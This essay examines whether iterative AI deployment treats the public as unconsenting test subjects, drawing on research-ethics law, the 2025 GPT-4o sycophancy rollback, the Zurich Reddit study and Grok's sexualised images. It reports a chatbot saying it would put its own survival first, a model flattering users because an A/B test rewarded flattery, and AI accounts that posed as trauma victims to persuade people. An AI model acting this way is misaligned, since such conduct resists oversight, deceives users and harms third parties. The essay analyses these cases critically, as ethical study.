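# The objection that iterative AI deployment uses the public as an unconsenting test population

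## Learning from deployment, and the charge against it

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to real users and using what happens to improve safeguards and later systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has publicly defended the practice since 2022, and Microsoft and Google gave similar reasons for releasing their early chatbots. Critics object that releasing a system partly to discover how it fails means testing it on the public, who never agreed to this.

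The objection concerns two groups of people. Users operate an AI system, directly or through a product built on it. Third parties are affected by a system without using it, such as someone who receives a fraudulent message that a chatbot wrote, or a client whose lawyer files a brief full of invented cases. Some critics object on behalf of users, others on behalf of everyone. The distinction matters because users have at least chosen to use the system.

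### The cycle

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company had deployed its language models since June 2020, when it first gave outside developers and researchers access through an API, an interface that lets others build products on a model without holding a copy of it. Before a release, staff run safety evaluations, and "red teams" attack the system to find its faults. The first release is small, and both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, started as private betas. If a customer wants to do something new with the model, the company may pilot that use before allowing it generally.

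Once people are using the system, the company monitors their use, reviews what customers are building, and limits how much text they can generate and how fast. After a safety incident or a major launch, staff review what happened and use what they learn to shape the rules, the filters and the next, larger release. By March 2022 OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for its API, saying it was now more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

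OpenAI's limit on the length of GPT-3's outputs is an example of what "learning" means in this cycle. The company set the limit because it worried that propagandists would use the model to write long misleading articles, as earlier influence operations had paid people to do. It then ran a pilot with a few customers who needed longer text, and found that the limit made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts, which boost misleading content already in circulation, were the bigger danger.

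### Three aims

OpenAI has added to its reasons for iterative deployment over time. In 2022 its main reason was that deployment produced evidence about misuse, meaning the use of an AI system to harm or wrong someone against the developer's rules. Staff had prepared for political propaganda and malware, but other abuses, such as spam for dubious medical products, were more common than they had expected. Existing academic tests were a poor guide because their designers seldom had a working product in mind. OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more about safety than research alone could have. It also conceded that what is useful to a user may be bad for society. Its example was fully automated copywriting, which could help people who produce content while degrading the information that everyone else relies on.

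OpenAI added a second aim in April 2023, a few months after it launched ChatGPT. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) repeats the argument that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, and that even after more than six months of safety work on GPT-4, OpenAI could not predict every way people would abuse its technology. But OpenAI now added that society needs time to adjust as AI systems grow more capable, and that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops further. It presented release as a way to give people that say, since those who have tried the tools can join the debate about them. The promise covers third parties as well as users, but it concerns the future course of AI and leaves open who has a say in whether a given system is released at all.

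OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* defends iterative deployment on the grounds that it improves understanding of safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and puts the benefits of AI into people's hands. OpenAI also explains there how its view has changed since 2019, when it at first held back GPT-2, an ancestor of the ChatGPT models, for fear of malicious uses. At that time it expected artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, today's systems would teach developers little about the one that matters, and the best they could do is practise being far more careful than today's systems seem to require. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each similar enough to the next that developers can apply what they learn from its problems. The safety case for releasing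 early depends on this expectation. OpenAI acknowledges that people who still expect a jump saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety. It also allows that some future systems may be too risky for general release, in which case it might restrict them to trusted users or closed environments.

The three aims call for different kinds of release. A developer can learn a good deal about misuse from a small, closely monitored beta. Giving society time to adapt requires a wide release, and many of the people who are supposed to adapt will never use the product. Benefit to users is the ordinary reason for selling anything, and it would hold even if the developer learned nothing. Most of the charge concerns the first aim. A company that wants to find out how people misuse a system has to give them the chance to misuse it, and it will not stop every attempt in time.

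Deployment also has a commercial motive, which OpenAI does not list among its three. Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, pointed out that a company with millions of users collects huge numbers of their questions and the system's answers, which its staff and contractors can use to improve the product. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Mims that any firm without such data, including his own, was at a huge disadvantage. OpenAI said openly in its April 2023 statement that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it.

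### The charge

Christopher Mims's column appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 25 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. It focused on Microsoft's new version of the Bing search engine, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Within two weeks of its launch, more than a million people in 169 countries had access. In one long conversation, the chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over theirs. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to six questions, and it continued with its plans to bring the system to Skype and its mobile apps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that showing such tools to the world early, "while still somewhat broken", was critical to getting them right.

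The experts Mims consulted agreed that this was an experiment but disagreed about what that implied. Mark Riedl, who studies AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called the releases premature. He said that drugs, vehicles, advertising and broadcasting all have to meet standards before they reach the public, while AI had none. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared OpenAI to someone who puts a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see whether it causes cancer. She was warning that some harms cannot be undone. She has found in her research that people form lasting opinions soon after they encounter a new subject, so they may keep believing a falsehood that a chatbot states confidently at that moment. Lambert accepted that everyone was a guinea pig but did not think this was a reason to stop. He expected many harms and thought it better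 that people see them coming. Mims allowed that there might be no other way to introduce the technology at scale. Calling people guinea pigs therefore does not by itself show that anyone has wronged them. The argument needs a further premise, usually that they did not consent.

The column also shifts between two populations. Its title says "we are all" guinea pigs, but its figures count people with access to Bing, and the data it describes come from people typing into chatbots. Kidd's comparison covers more people, since drinking water goes to everybody in town. The narrower reading returned in the headline *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026), which refers only to users and leaves out third parties. The article appeared in The New Republic on 9 November 2026, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public. Its standfirst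 credits the company with an effort to make its products safe and adds that "troubling questions remain".

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher of science at the Florida Institute of Technology, raised the issue of consent explicitly in a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. Altman had just told a developers' conference that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address the safety problems of AI. Mizrahi imagined a drug company, XPharma, saying the same about a drug it knows has safety problems. The company wants people to start taking the drug now, to get a feel for what the world will be like as such drugs grow more effective. Nobody would take the announcement seriously, he wrote, because a drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it for general use, through trials on patients who have volunteered and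 know what they are volunteering for. Technology companies, he argued, instead use "all of us as guinea pigs without our consent". He wanted them to bear the burden of proof and run controlled tests on informed volunteers before any general release.

Mizrahi's weaker complaint was that the phrase was empty, because releasing a faulty product again and again does nothing to fix it. Altman may not have explained the mechanism on stage, but OpenAI had written the year before that it monitors use and then changes the rules and filters. That does not answer the complaint about consent, because even if the cycle works exactly as OpenAI describes, it will include people who did not volunteer. How well the comparison with drugs holds up is a separate question.

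Linnet Taylor, who studies how institutions govern data, takes the widest view of who the subjects are. Her essay *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* after the European Union launched its AI testing facilities in 2023, places chatbots in a longer line of technology trials on populations with little power to refuse. These include payment and biometric systems in refugee camps, and housing that families get rent-free in exchange for living inside a permanent marketing experiment. She connects these trials with the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which a product is never finished and the company observes its users in real time. She considers generative AI the extreme case because no formal mechanism exists for weighing the possible harms and because it is already part of applications that people would struggle to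 avoid. Her examples of harm include students who cheat and lawyers who file briefs citing nonexistent cases, both of which partly harm people who never used the system. She argues that regulation leaves individuals responsible for using AI safely when they are actually subjects of an experiment "being conducted across society". She wants the authorities to redefine an experiment so that the definition no longer assumes one visible group of participants.

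Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer and Turing Award winner, made the same claim at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026. He said that we are "all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" in the hands of about a dozen people, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. He said companies in aviation, construction and pharmaceuticals must demonstrate safety to independent evaluators, whereas AI companies do much of the evaluating themselves. Six weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had argued that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all." He wanted developers to have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and governments to license the most advanced systems as they license medicines and aircraft.

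Mizrahi and Bengio ask for different things. Mizrahi wants volunteers who each agree for themselves. Bengio speaks on behalf of everyone on Earth, and he wants outside experts to check the system and the public to decide through its governments, rather than each person being asked individually. Both demands have a place in research ethics.

### Consent, review boards and the Common Rule

Informed consent is voluntary agreement to a risk by someone who knows what the risk is and is free to refuse or withdraw. Its best-known modern statement is the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which American judges included in their verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The first of its ten points requires the subject's voluntary consent.

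An ethics review board is an independent committee that must approve a study on people before it starts. Americans call it an institutional review board, or IRB. Congress required such boards for much federally funded research in 1974, after the public learned that the US Public Health Service had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for four decades to study the disease. The same law created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report of 1979. Boards still work from the report's three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice in choosing who bears the risks.

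The Common Rule is the US federal regulation that protects people in research that the government funds or conducts. It builds on the Belmont principles and is named for the common text that many federal agencies adopted in 1991. It requires informed consent and a review board's approval for most of the studies it covers, but it exempts some low-risk research and lets a board waive consent under set conditions.

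### The argument in steps

None of the critics sets out a complete argument, but their statements combine into one.

1. A release made to learn is an experiment. The developers supply the evidence for this step when they write that they must test systems in the real world and learn from how people use and abuse them.
2. Such a release puts third parties at risk. Kidd's drinking water and Taylor's experiment across society both make this point, and OpenAI's remark about automated copywriting concedes a mild version of it.
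3. Experiments that put people at risk need the consent of those people or, failing that, independent approval. This step comes from research ethics. Mizrahi relies on the first half of it, and Bengio's call for independent experts is closer to the second.
4. AI releases have neither. Users accept terms of service, nobody asks third parties anything, and the company that built the system decides when to release it.
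5. So AI releases wrong the people they expose to risk, including those who never come to any harm.

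## Whether releasing an AI product is an experiment

People who argue about whether an AI release is an experiment often mean different things by the word. Research regulators mean a planned study meant to add to general knowledge. Engineering ethicists mean putting any sufficiently new technology into use, whatever the seller intends. An AI release can easily meet the ethicists' definition without meeting the regulators'.

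The demand for consent or independent approval comes from research ethics, which developed around planned studies. A critic who shows only that nobody knows how a chatbot will affect society, and then asks for the safeguards of a clinical trial, has switched from one meaning of "experiment" (an action with unknown effects) to another (a planned study). The critic may still be right, but needs to explain why those safeguards should also apply to releasing a product.

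### What research law counts

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". That wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014), from the year Facebook's best-known experiment was published, and in UNC's glossary *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*, which uses the current rule. The definition includes testing and evaluation. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

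Universities have to apply this definition to borderline projects. Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* defines a systematic investigation as one that follows a methodical plan and addresses a well-defined question. It defines generalizable knowledge as information that the investigator expects to expand what a scholarly field knows. On this reading, a shoe shop that compares two window displays by counting customers is not doing research, even if it is methodical, because its aim is to sell more shoes.

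The word "designed" therefore makes the definition depend largely on intent. Two investigators could do the same things to the same people, and only the one who meant to contribute to a field would be doing research. A company that keeps its results private is also further from meeting the definition than one that publishes them, although secrecy does not benefit the people in the test.

American law does not always require research to aim at general knowledge. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, as Marshall University's *What Constitutes Research* summarises them, research is any experiment that involves a test article and one or more human subjects, if the product must go to the agency first. A drug company that only wants to know whether its own pill works is still doing research under this definition, which is why Mizrahi's imaginary XPharma would break these rules and a chatbot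 company does not.

### What engineering ethicists count

The wider meaning of "experiment" goes back to *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook that Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger first published in 1983. They described engineering as a form of social experimentation, because engineers cannot fully know what their products will do once people use them, and proposed informed consent as its governing principle. A later talk, *Computing applications as social experimentation*, applied the idea to computers. The speaker argued that creating a new mode of computing in a laboratory is a technological experiment, and that giving it to the public for routine use is a social one.

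The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) explained in *Society as a laboratory* why this kind of experiment is hard to avoid. Society lets scientists make mistakes freely because the mistakes are supposed to stay inside the laboratory, but some knowledge comes only from use. The real test of a theory about how a reactor will fail is the kind of accident the theory is meant to prevent. In 1975, someone looking for leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. The previous year's official safety study had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. When engineers later simulated such fires, they found unexpected weaknesses in almost every American reactor. AI developers are in a similar position with misuse. OpenAI, for example, prepared for propaganda but encountered spam for dubious medical products.

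Krohn and Weyer thought it "too extensive" to call every change in society an experiment, and they set three requirements. Someone has to form hypotheses about what will happen. Those hypotheses have to be testable in the situation, with some control over the conditions and arrangements for observing the effects. There also has to be an organised research process connected to scientific institutions. Different actors can meet different requirements, so a company that is simply trading can be part of an experiment that scientists are observing. Where there is no organised research, Krohn and Weyer preferred to speak of hazardous change. On this account, a firm that released a chatbot and looked only at its sales figures would be exposing the public to risk without experimenting on it.

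They applied these conditions generously. For example, they reconstructed ordinary Boeing 737-400 flights before a January 1989 crash, which killed 44 people by their count, as an "implicit" experiment on the engine and the emergency procedures. The airlines were just flying passengers. If those flights count as an experiment, the three conditions exclude very little.

The most useful definition comes from the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel, whose *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its social benefits and risks. Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, was experimental by this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for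 more than fifty years but have hardly begun to store the waste, which must be kept safely for up to 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that answers questions is less experimental now than in 2022, but a new ability or a new group of users can bring effects that nobody has experience of.

Van de Poel argues that introducing such a technology is a de facto social experiment even when the developer has made every reasonable effort to foresee the consequences. He does not mean this as an accusation. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma: people can change a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is often too entrenched to change. He proposes introducing the technology gradually, monitoring what happens and adjusting, which turns a de facto experiment into a deliberate and more responsible one. This looks much like iterative deployment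 as OpenAI describes it. His objection would be to a badly run experiment, and he sets sixteen conditions for running one acceptably.

### Three ways to release a model

A developer with a new version of a chatbot can release it to everyone at once, or to a small percentage of users and then gradually to more. The developer can also run an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results.

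If everyone gets the new version at once, the developer has no comparison group and will struggle to separate the model's effects from those of other events at the time. The developer may monitor the results closely, but it is mainly supplying a product, so the release is unlikely to count as research under the Common Rule. Whether the release is a social experiment in van de Poel's sense depends on how new the system is, so the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surely was one, but a minor bug fix is not.

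A gradual rollout is more methodical, at least if the developer decides in advance what it will watch for and what would make it stop. The users who are still waiting provide a rough comparison. What the developer wants to know is whether this version is fit to go further, which is knowledge about a product, so the regulator's definition probably still does not apply. The uncertainty is the same as in a general release, but fewer users face it at the start. (The percentage counts only users. If one of them writes fraudulent messages with the model, the people who receive them are outside the percentage.)

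An A/B test uses the same logic as a clinical trial. The company assigns people to versions at random, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the version they got. The company is also intervening with people and collecting information about them, so the test meets every part of the Common Rule's definition except, usually, the aim of adding to general knowledge. The same test could answer both a product question, such as which of two models customers prefer, and a psychological one, such as whether flattery makes people come back. Yet by van de Poel's standard many A/B tests are not experimental, because there is already ample experience with what they vary, such as the colour of buttons.

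So the quality of an experiment is independent of the danger to the people in it. Even an excellent test of button colours needs no ethics board, but an abrupt general release of an unfamiliar system could harm many people while barely qualifying as an investigation. The Common Rule's definition is therefore a poor guide for anyone mainly concerned with protecting people from risk.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

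OpenAI used all three methods in quick succession when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. Before an update, staff run automated evaluations and safety checks, and experts chat with the model to see how it feels. If the results are good, the company runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product.

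*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers built many candidates for this update and put a handful into an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised the user too much, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It followed the users' preference over the team's objection, and later called this "the wrong call".

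The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints began immediately. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It initially attributed the problem to several changes that had combined badly, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

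OpenAI's A/B test and general release were not regulated research under the Common Rule, because the company was spending its own money and ran the test to choose a model. The release looks much more like an experiment under Krohn and Weyer's conditions. OpenAI expected the public to react as its sample had, watched early use for two days, and turned the result into new evaluations. The only condition the release may not meet is a link to scientific institutions. OpenAI also learned more from the general release than from the A/B test, though the release was the stage with the least experimental design and the most people.

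The A/B test went wrong because it measured whether people liked the model and came back to it. A flattering model does well on both measures, so the test rewarded flattery. An ethics board might have asked what the company would count as harm and how it would notice. The board might also have missed the problem, as OpenAI's automated evaluations did, or approved the update despite the tone team's doubts, but nobody outside the company was in a position to ask those questions.

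Return visits are an especially poor measure of whether people are well. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day because it has convinced him that he lives in a simulation would count as a success on a measure of daily use. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases come from the spring and summer of 2025, and they are not results of HH, the April update, which was live for only a few days. The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged at the time.

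OpenAI had already shown that it could study such effects in another way. In the autumn of 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 other users. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The 981 people had signed up for a study. The users in the A/B test apparently had not, since OpenAI promised afterwards to add, in some cases, a trial phase that people could opt into. (They had accepted its terms of service, but whether that amounts to consent is a separate question.)

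### When a university is involved

The difference between company and university rules is easiest to see in a study where both might apply. The standard example is Facebook's "emotional contagion" study, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. As Mollen (2024) describes in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, researchers at Facebook changed the number of positive or negative posts in certain users' news feeds, then checked whether those users' own posts became more positive or more negative. The users did not know, and Facebook sought no ethical review. It gave the data to researchers at Cornell University.

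The Cornell researchers did go to their review board, which decided that no review was necessary because they were using data Facebook had collected before Cornell became involved. That decision covered only the work of Cornell's staff. No board ever considered whether Facebook should have tried to alter people's moods without telling them. According to Swissinfo, Facebook defended the experiment as an important test of the emotional effect of its news feed, and later admitted that it had gone about it in the wrong way. The manipulation was both a product test for Facebook and a contribution to psychology for its Cornell co-authors. If Facebook had worked alone, nobody would have had a reason to approach a board.

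In the second case the university ran the study itself. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion for others to dispute and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a randomised design with three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the language models saw only the post. In the "personalised" condition, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. For each post the system drafted 16 replies, another model picked the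 best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that their authors or moderators later deleted, which left 478. Losing more than half of the posts is a weakness because the deleted ones may have differed from the rest. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with a human baseline of about 3%. The margins of error for personalised and generic replies overlap almost entirely (13% to 25% and 12% to 23%), so there is no good evidence that secretly profiling people made the replies more persuasive.

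The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment on Saturday 26 April 2025, the day after OpenAI finished rolling out HH. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

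An ethics committee had reviewed this study beforehand. The team submitted a project of four studies in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, and the committee called the Reddit part "exceptionally challenging" and asked for a better justification. It also advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, as The Washington Post (2025) reported, and the researchers followed neither recommendation. Afterwards the lead researcher received a formal warning and the committee announced a stricter review process. The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within days it said the results would not be published, and Reddit was considering legal action, according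 to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

So review did not protect the forum's members. But because of it, the researchers had to describe their plan to outsiders, there was a standard to hold them to, and someone could discipline them. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, explained the standard in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), saying that people in a scientific study are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them of the risks, even low ones.

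In the United States, a board can waive consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers must then show: that the risk is minimal, that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, that the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and that they will inform people afterwards where appropriate. It would have been sensible to ask OpenAI to show the same for its test of HH, and the company might have been able to. A board might well have waived consent for a short comparison of two chatbots.

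Companies sometimes intrude less than academic researchers. OpenAI also used r/ChangeMyView to measure how persuasive its models were, but it worked from a downloaded copy of the discussions, and the moderators cited this as the method the Zurich team should have used. However, OpenAI chose this method itself, and no research regulation would have stopped it from testing persuasion on its own customers.

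Some companies have set up their own review bodies. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, mentions one at Microsoft Research, from 2013, and one at Google DeepMind, where McKee works, from 2019. Review is still patchy even for work that is plainly research. McKee had a language model read the papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of those that collected data from human participants, only about a quarter reported independent ethical review and fewer than a fifth reported consent. Some studies may have had both without reporting them.

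### Whether anything justifies the gap

Mollen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that nothing justifies requiring ethics review for university research but not for company research. He grants that many companies have ethics committees and codes, but says university review differs because it is mandatory, is imposed by outsiders and can stop a study. He considers four differences between the two kinds of research that might justify treating them differently.

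Mollen argues that a difference in risk does not justify regulating academic experiments more strictly than company ones, because both kinds can be dangerous or harmless. An experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, while many university studies are harmless questionnaires. This is right, but it does not settle how much regulation is worthwhile. If most company tests are like the one with the buttons, requiring companies to submit every test would be burdensome and protect few people. That is a reason to regulate tests according to their risk, which would still be better than regulating them according to who funds them.

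Setting does not distinguish academic research from company research either, because academics and companies both run studies in the real world, sometimes on the same website. There may be good reasons to relax the rules for research in public places, but they would apply to both.

The next possible distinction is the goal of the research, which the Common Rule uses to decide what it covers. Mollen points out that universities also do commercially useful research and that companies also investigate social problems or satisfy their curiosity. He allows that a particular goal can sometimes outweigh a particular protection, but he rejects the idea that a commercial goal should remove the protections by default. This seems to be his strongest point. The profit motive is, if anything, a reason for more outside scrutiny, and a Facebook user whose feed turned gloomy was affected in the same way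 whatever the researchers' goal.

Mollen is least sure about professional roles, and admits that this part of his argument is inconclusive. Scientists have accepted special duties towards the people they study, perhaps because they live on public money or because science depends on public trust. Mollen answers that companies also need trust and benefit from publicly funded goods such as roads, and that public bodies often run policy experiments without ethics review. He also objects to placing the heaviest duties on whichever profession is most willing to accept them. Medical researchers did not readily accept theirs at first.

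Mollen's second, independent argument is that when only some research is subject to review, people can move their work to where the rules do not apply. He calls this research ethics regulatory arbitrage. For example, an academic who could not get approval to collect certain data can let an industry partner collect it, then analyse it as an existing dataset. Mollen does not accuse the Cornell researchers of planning this, but he notes that anyone could do the same on purpose. The opportunity is common because much AI research is a collaboration between companies and universities.

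Mollen concedes that consistency could also be achieved by lowering the standard for academics. As the legal scholar James Grimmelmann has pointed out, if company experiments need no consent or oversight, then perhaps academic ones don't either. Mollen thinks the case for raising the standard for companies is stronger, but he leaves it to others to make. He also concedes that there is little evidence on whether ethics review reduces harm. Someone who thinks review boards mostly produce paperwork could therefore accept his argument about inconsistency and conclude that universities should have the same freedom as OpenAI.

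He looks to the European Union's AI Act as a model of stricter rules, since it regulates some tests based on the type of test, regardless of who runs it. As he summarises it, a developer that tests a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions outside a supervised scheme has to seek the participants' informed consent, submit a plan to the authorities, limit the test's duration and ensure that the system's decisions can be reversed. These rules concern high-risk systems on their way to market, so they would not obviously cover a comparison of two versions of a chatbot already on sale.

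Mollen's argument is about testing, so it best supports the critics' case for extending the safeguards of research ethics where a developer is clearly running a test, as in the A/B test on HH. It offers weaker support for the claim that every new product release requires those safeguards.

### Learning as a by-product

A developer can answer that it is selling a product and that every business learns from its customers. This answer has some merit. A surgeon learns from every operation, but the patients are not research subjects, because the surgeon is operating for their sake. The case is different if the surgeon tosses a coin to decide which of two techniques each patient gets, in order to compare them, because the wish to learn then determines how the patient is treated.

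By that standard, the answer fails for A/B tests. People who opened ChatGPT in April 2025 wanted help with something, and OpenAI gave some of them HH to find out how they would react. OpenAI could say it believed HH was an improvement, so it wasn't giving anyone worse service on purpose. Doctors who run trials can often say the same about a new treatment, and that helps make the trial acceptable, but they are still running an experiment.

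When a developer rolls out a new version gradually because it wants to learn from the release, the effect is mostly that people get the version later. The developer hardly needs to call the learning a by-product, since it can say that it is being careful.

The answer is strongest for a general release, which a company would usually want to make even if it learned nothing. But developers have undermined it by giving learning as a reason to release, which would make learning more than a by-product. OpenAI has given this reason since 2022, and Altman called it critical to show people tools that were still somewhat broken. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI again wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems.

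A more careful developer could say that it welcomes what it learns but never lets this affect its decisions. This is true if it would have released the same system, at the same time and to as many people, without the chance to learn anything from them. Otherwise, some people faced a risk so that the developer could learn, which put them in much the same position as research subjects. An outsider can rarely tell which is the case, because what a company learns from its users also makes the product sell better. Purpose is therefore a bad basis for deciding who gets protection, particularly when the company describes its own purpose.

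Whether a release is an experiment in van de Poel's sense depends on how much experience people have with the technology, not on anyone's motives. A developer with no interest in learning from the release would expose the public to the same unknowns and would be less likely to notice when something went wrong.

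## How people who do not use a system are exposed to it

The second step of the argument is that a release puts third parties at risk. This is easy to show in general, but the harm is hard to measure in any particular case because people faked photographs, killed relatives and broke into computers long before chatbots. Only harm that third parties would have escaped without the release can be attributed to it.

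A system can affect non-users in at least four ways. A user can target someone with it. A user can become convinced of something while talking to it and act on that belief. An agent, a system that carries out tasks such as filling in web forms, can affect outsiders directly through its actions. Finally, many people can each use a system in a small way, with an effect that shows up only in the total.

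### A user targets someone

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, works inside his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people. They could ask Grok to undress a woman, put her in a bikini or change her pose, and Grok publicly posted millions of the resulting images. The company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

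There are two good estimates of the scale. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and estimated conservatively that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over eleven days. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that time and classified them with the help of AI (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). It judged 12,995 of the sample to be sexualised and scaled up (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The two estimates are similar for images of women, which make up almost 2 million of the centre's total, over a slightly longer period.

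With a sample that large, chance could put the estimate of 3 million out by only about 1%. The bigger uncertainties are what counts as sexualised and how reliably the software recognised it. The centre's estimate of about 23,000 images of children in eleven days must rest on only about a hundred images in the sample. Chance alone could put it out by a fifth, though even a fifth fewer would be horrifying.

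Neither figure is a count of victims, because one woman may appear in many images and a picture does not show whether the person in it is real or agreed to it. Musk reposted bikini pictures of himself and of Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. On the other hand, both counts leave out anything that users made with Grok and kept private.

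Most of the millions of fake nude images that people made and published with Grok in nine days would probably not have existed without its release. Anyone who wanted such a picture of a colleague could already have made one with editing software or a specialised app, and some Grok users would have done so. But Grok removed the effort and, at first, the cost, and it immediately showed the picture to an audience. Many users were probably also joining in with something they had just seen on X.

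xAI hardly needed to monitor anything to find out. The images were on its sister company's network, and its owner was reposting some of the milder ones. The first restriction still took eleven days and the second sixteen, and the estimates of the damage came from a newspaper and a campaign group. It is not even clear how much of this broke xAI's rules, when the feature existed to alter photographs of real people. Whatever xAI's reasons for the release, events followed the same order as in OpenAI's learning cycle: a release, then complaints, then tighter limits. The people who paid for the lesson were mostly women in photographs, who did not have to be Grok users to appear in one. (Whether anyone had to ask them first is a separate question.)

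By the time The New York Times published its count on 22 January, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating whether the images broke local laws. The European Union later banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act that came into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). It is too early to know how well the ban works, but banning a kind of product has a clear advantage for third parties because it doesn't depend on each of them finding the picture and complaining.

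### A user acts on a system's encouragement

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, a former technology worker. Police said that in early August 2025 he beat and strangled her and then killed himself (Fortune, 2025). Officials ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide, according to CBS News. Soelberg had been talking to ChatGPT for months, and his Instagram and YouTube posts showed him using it.

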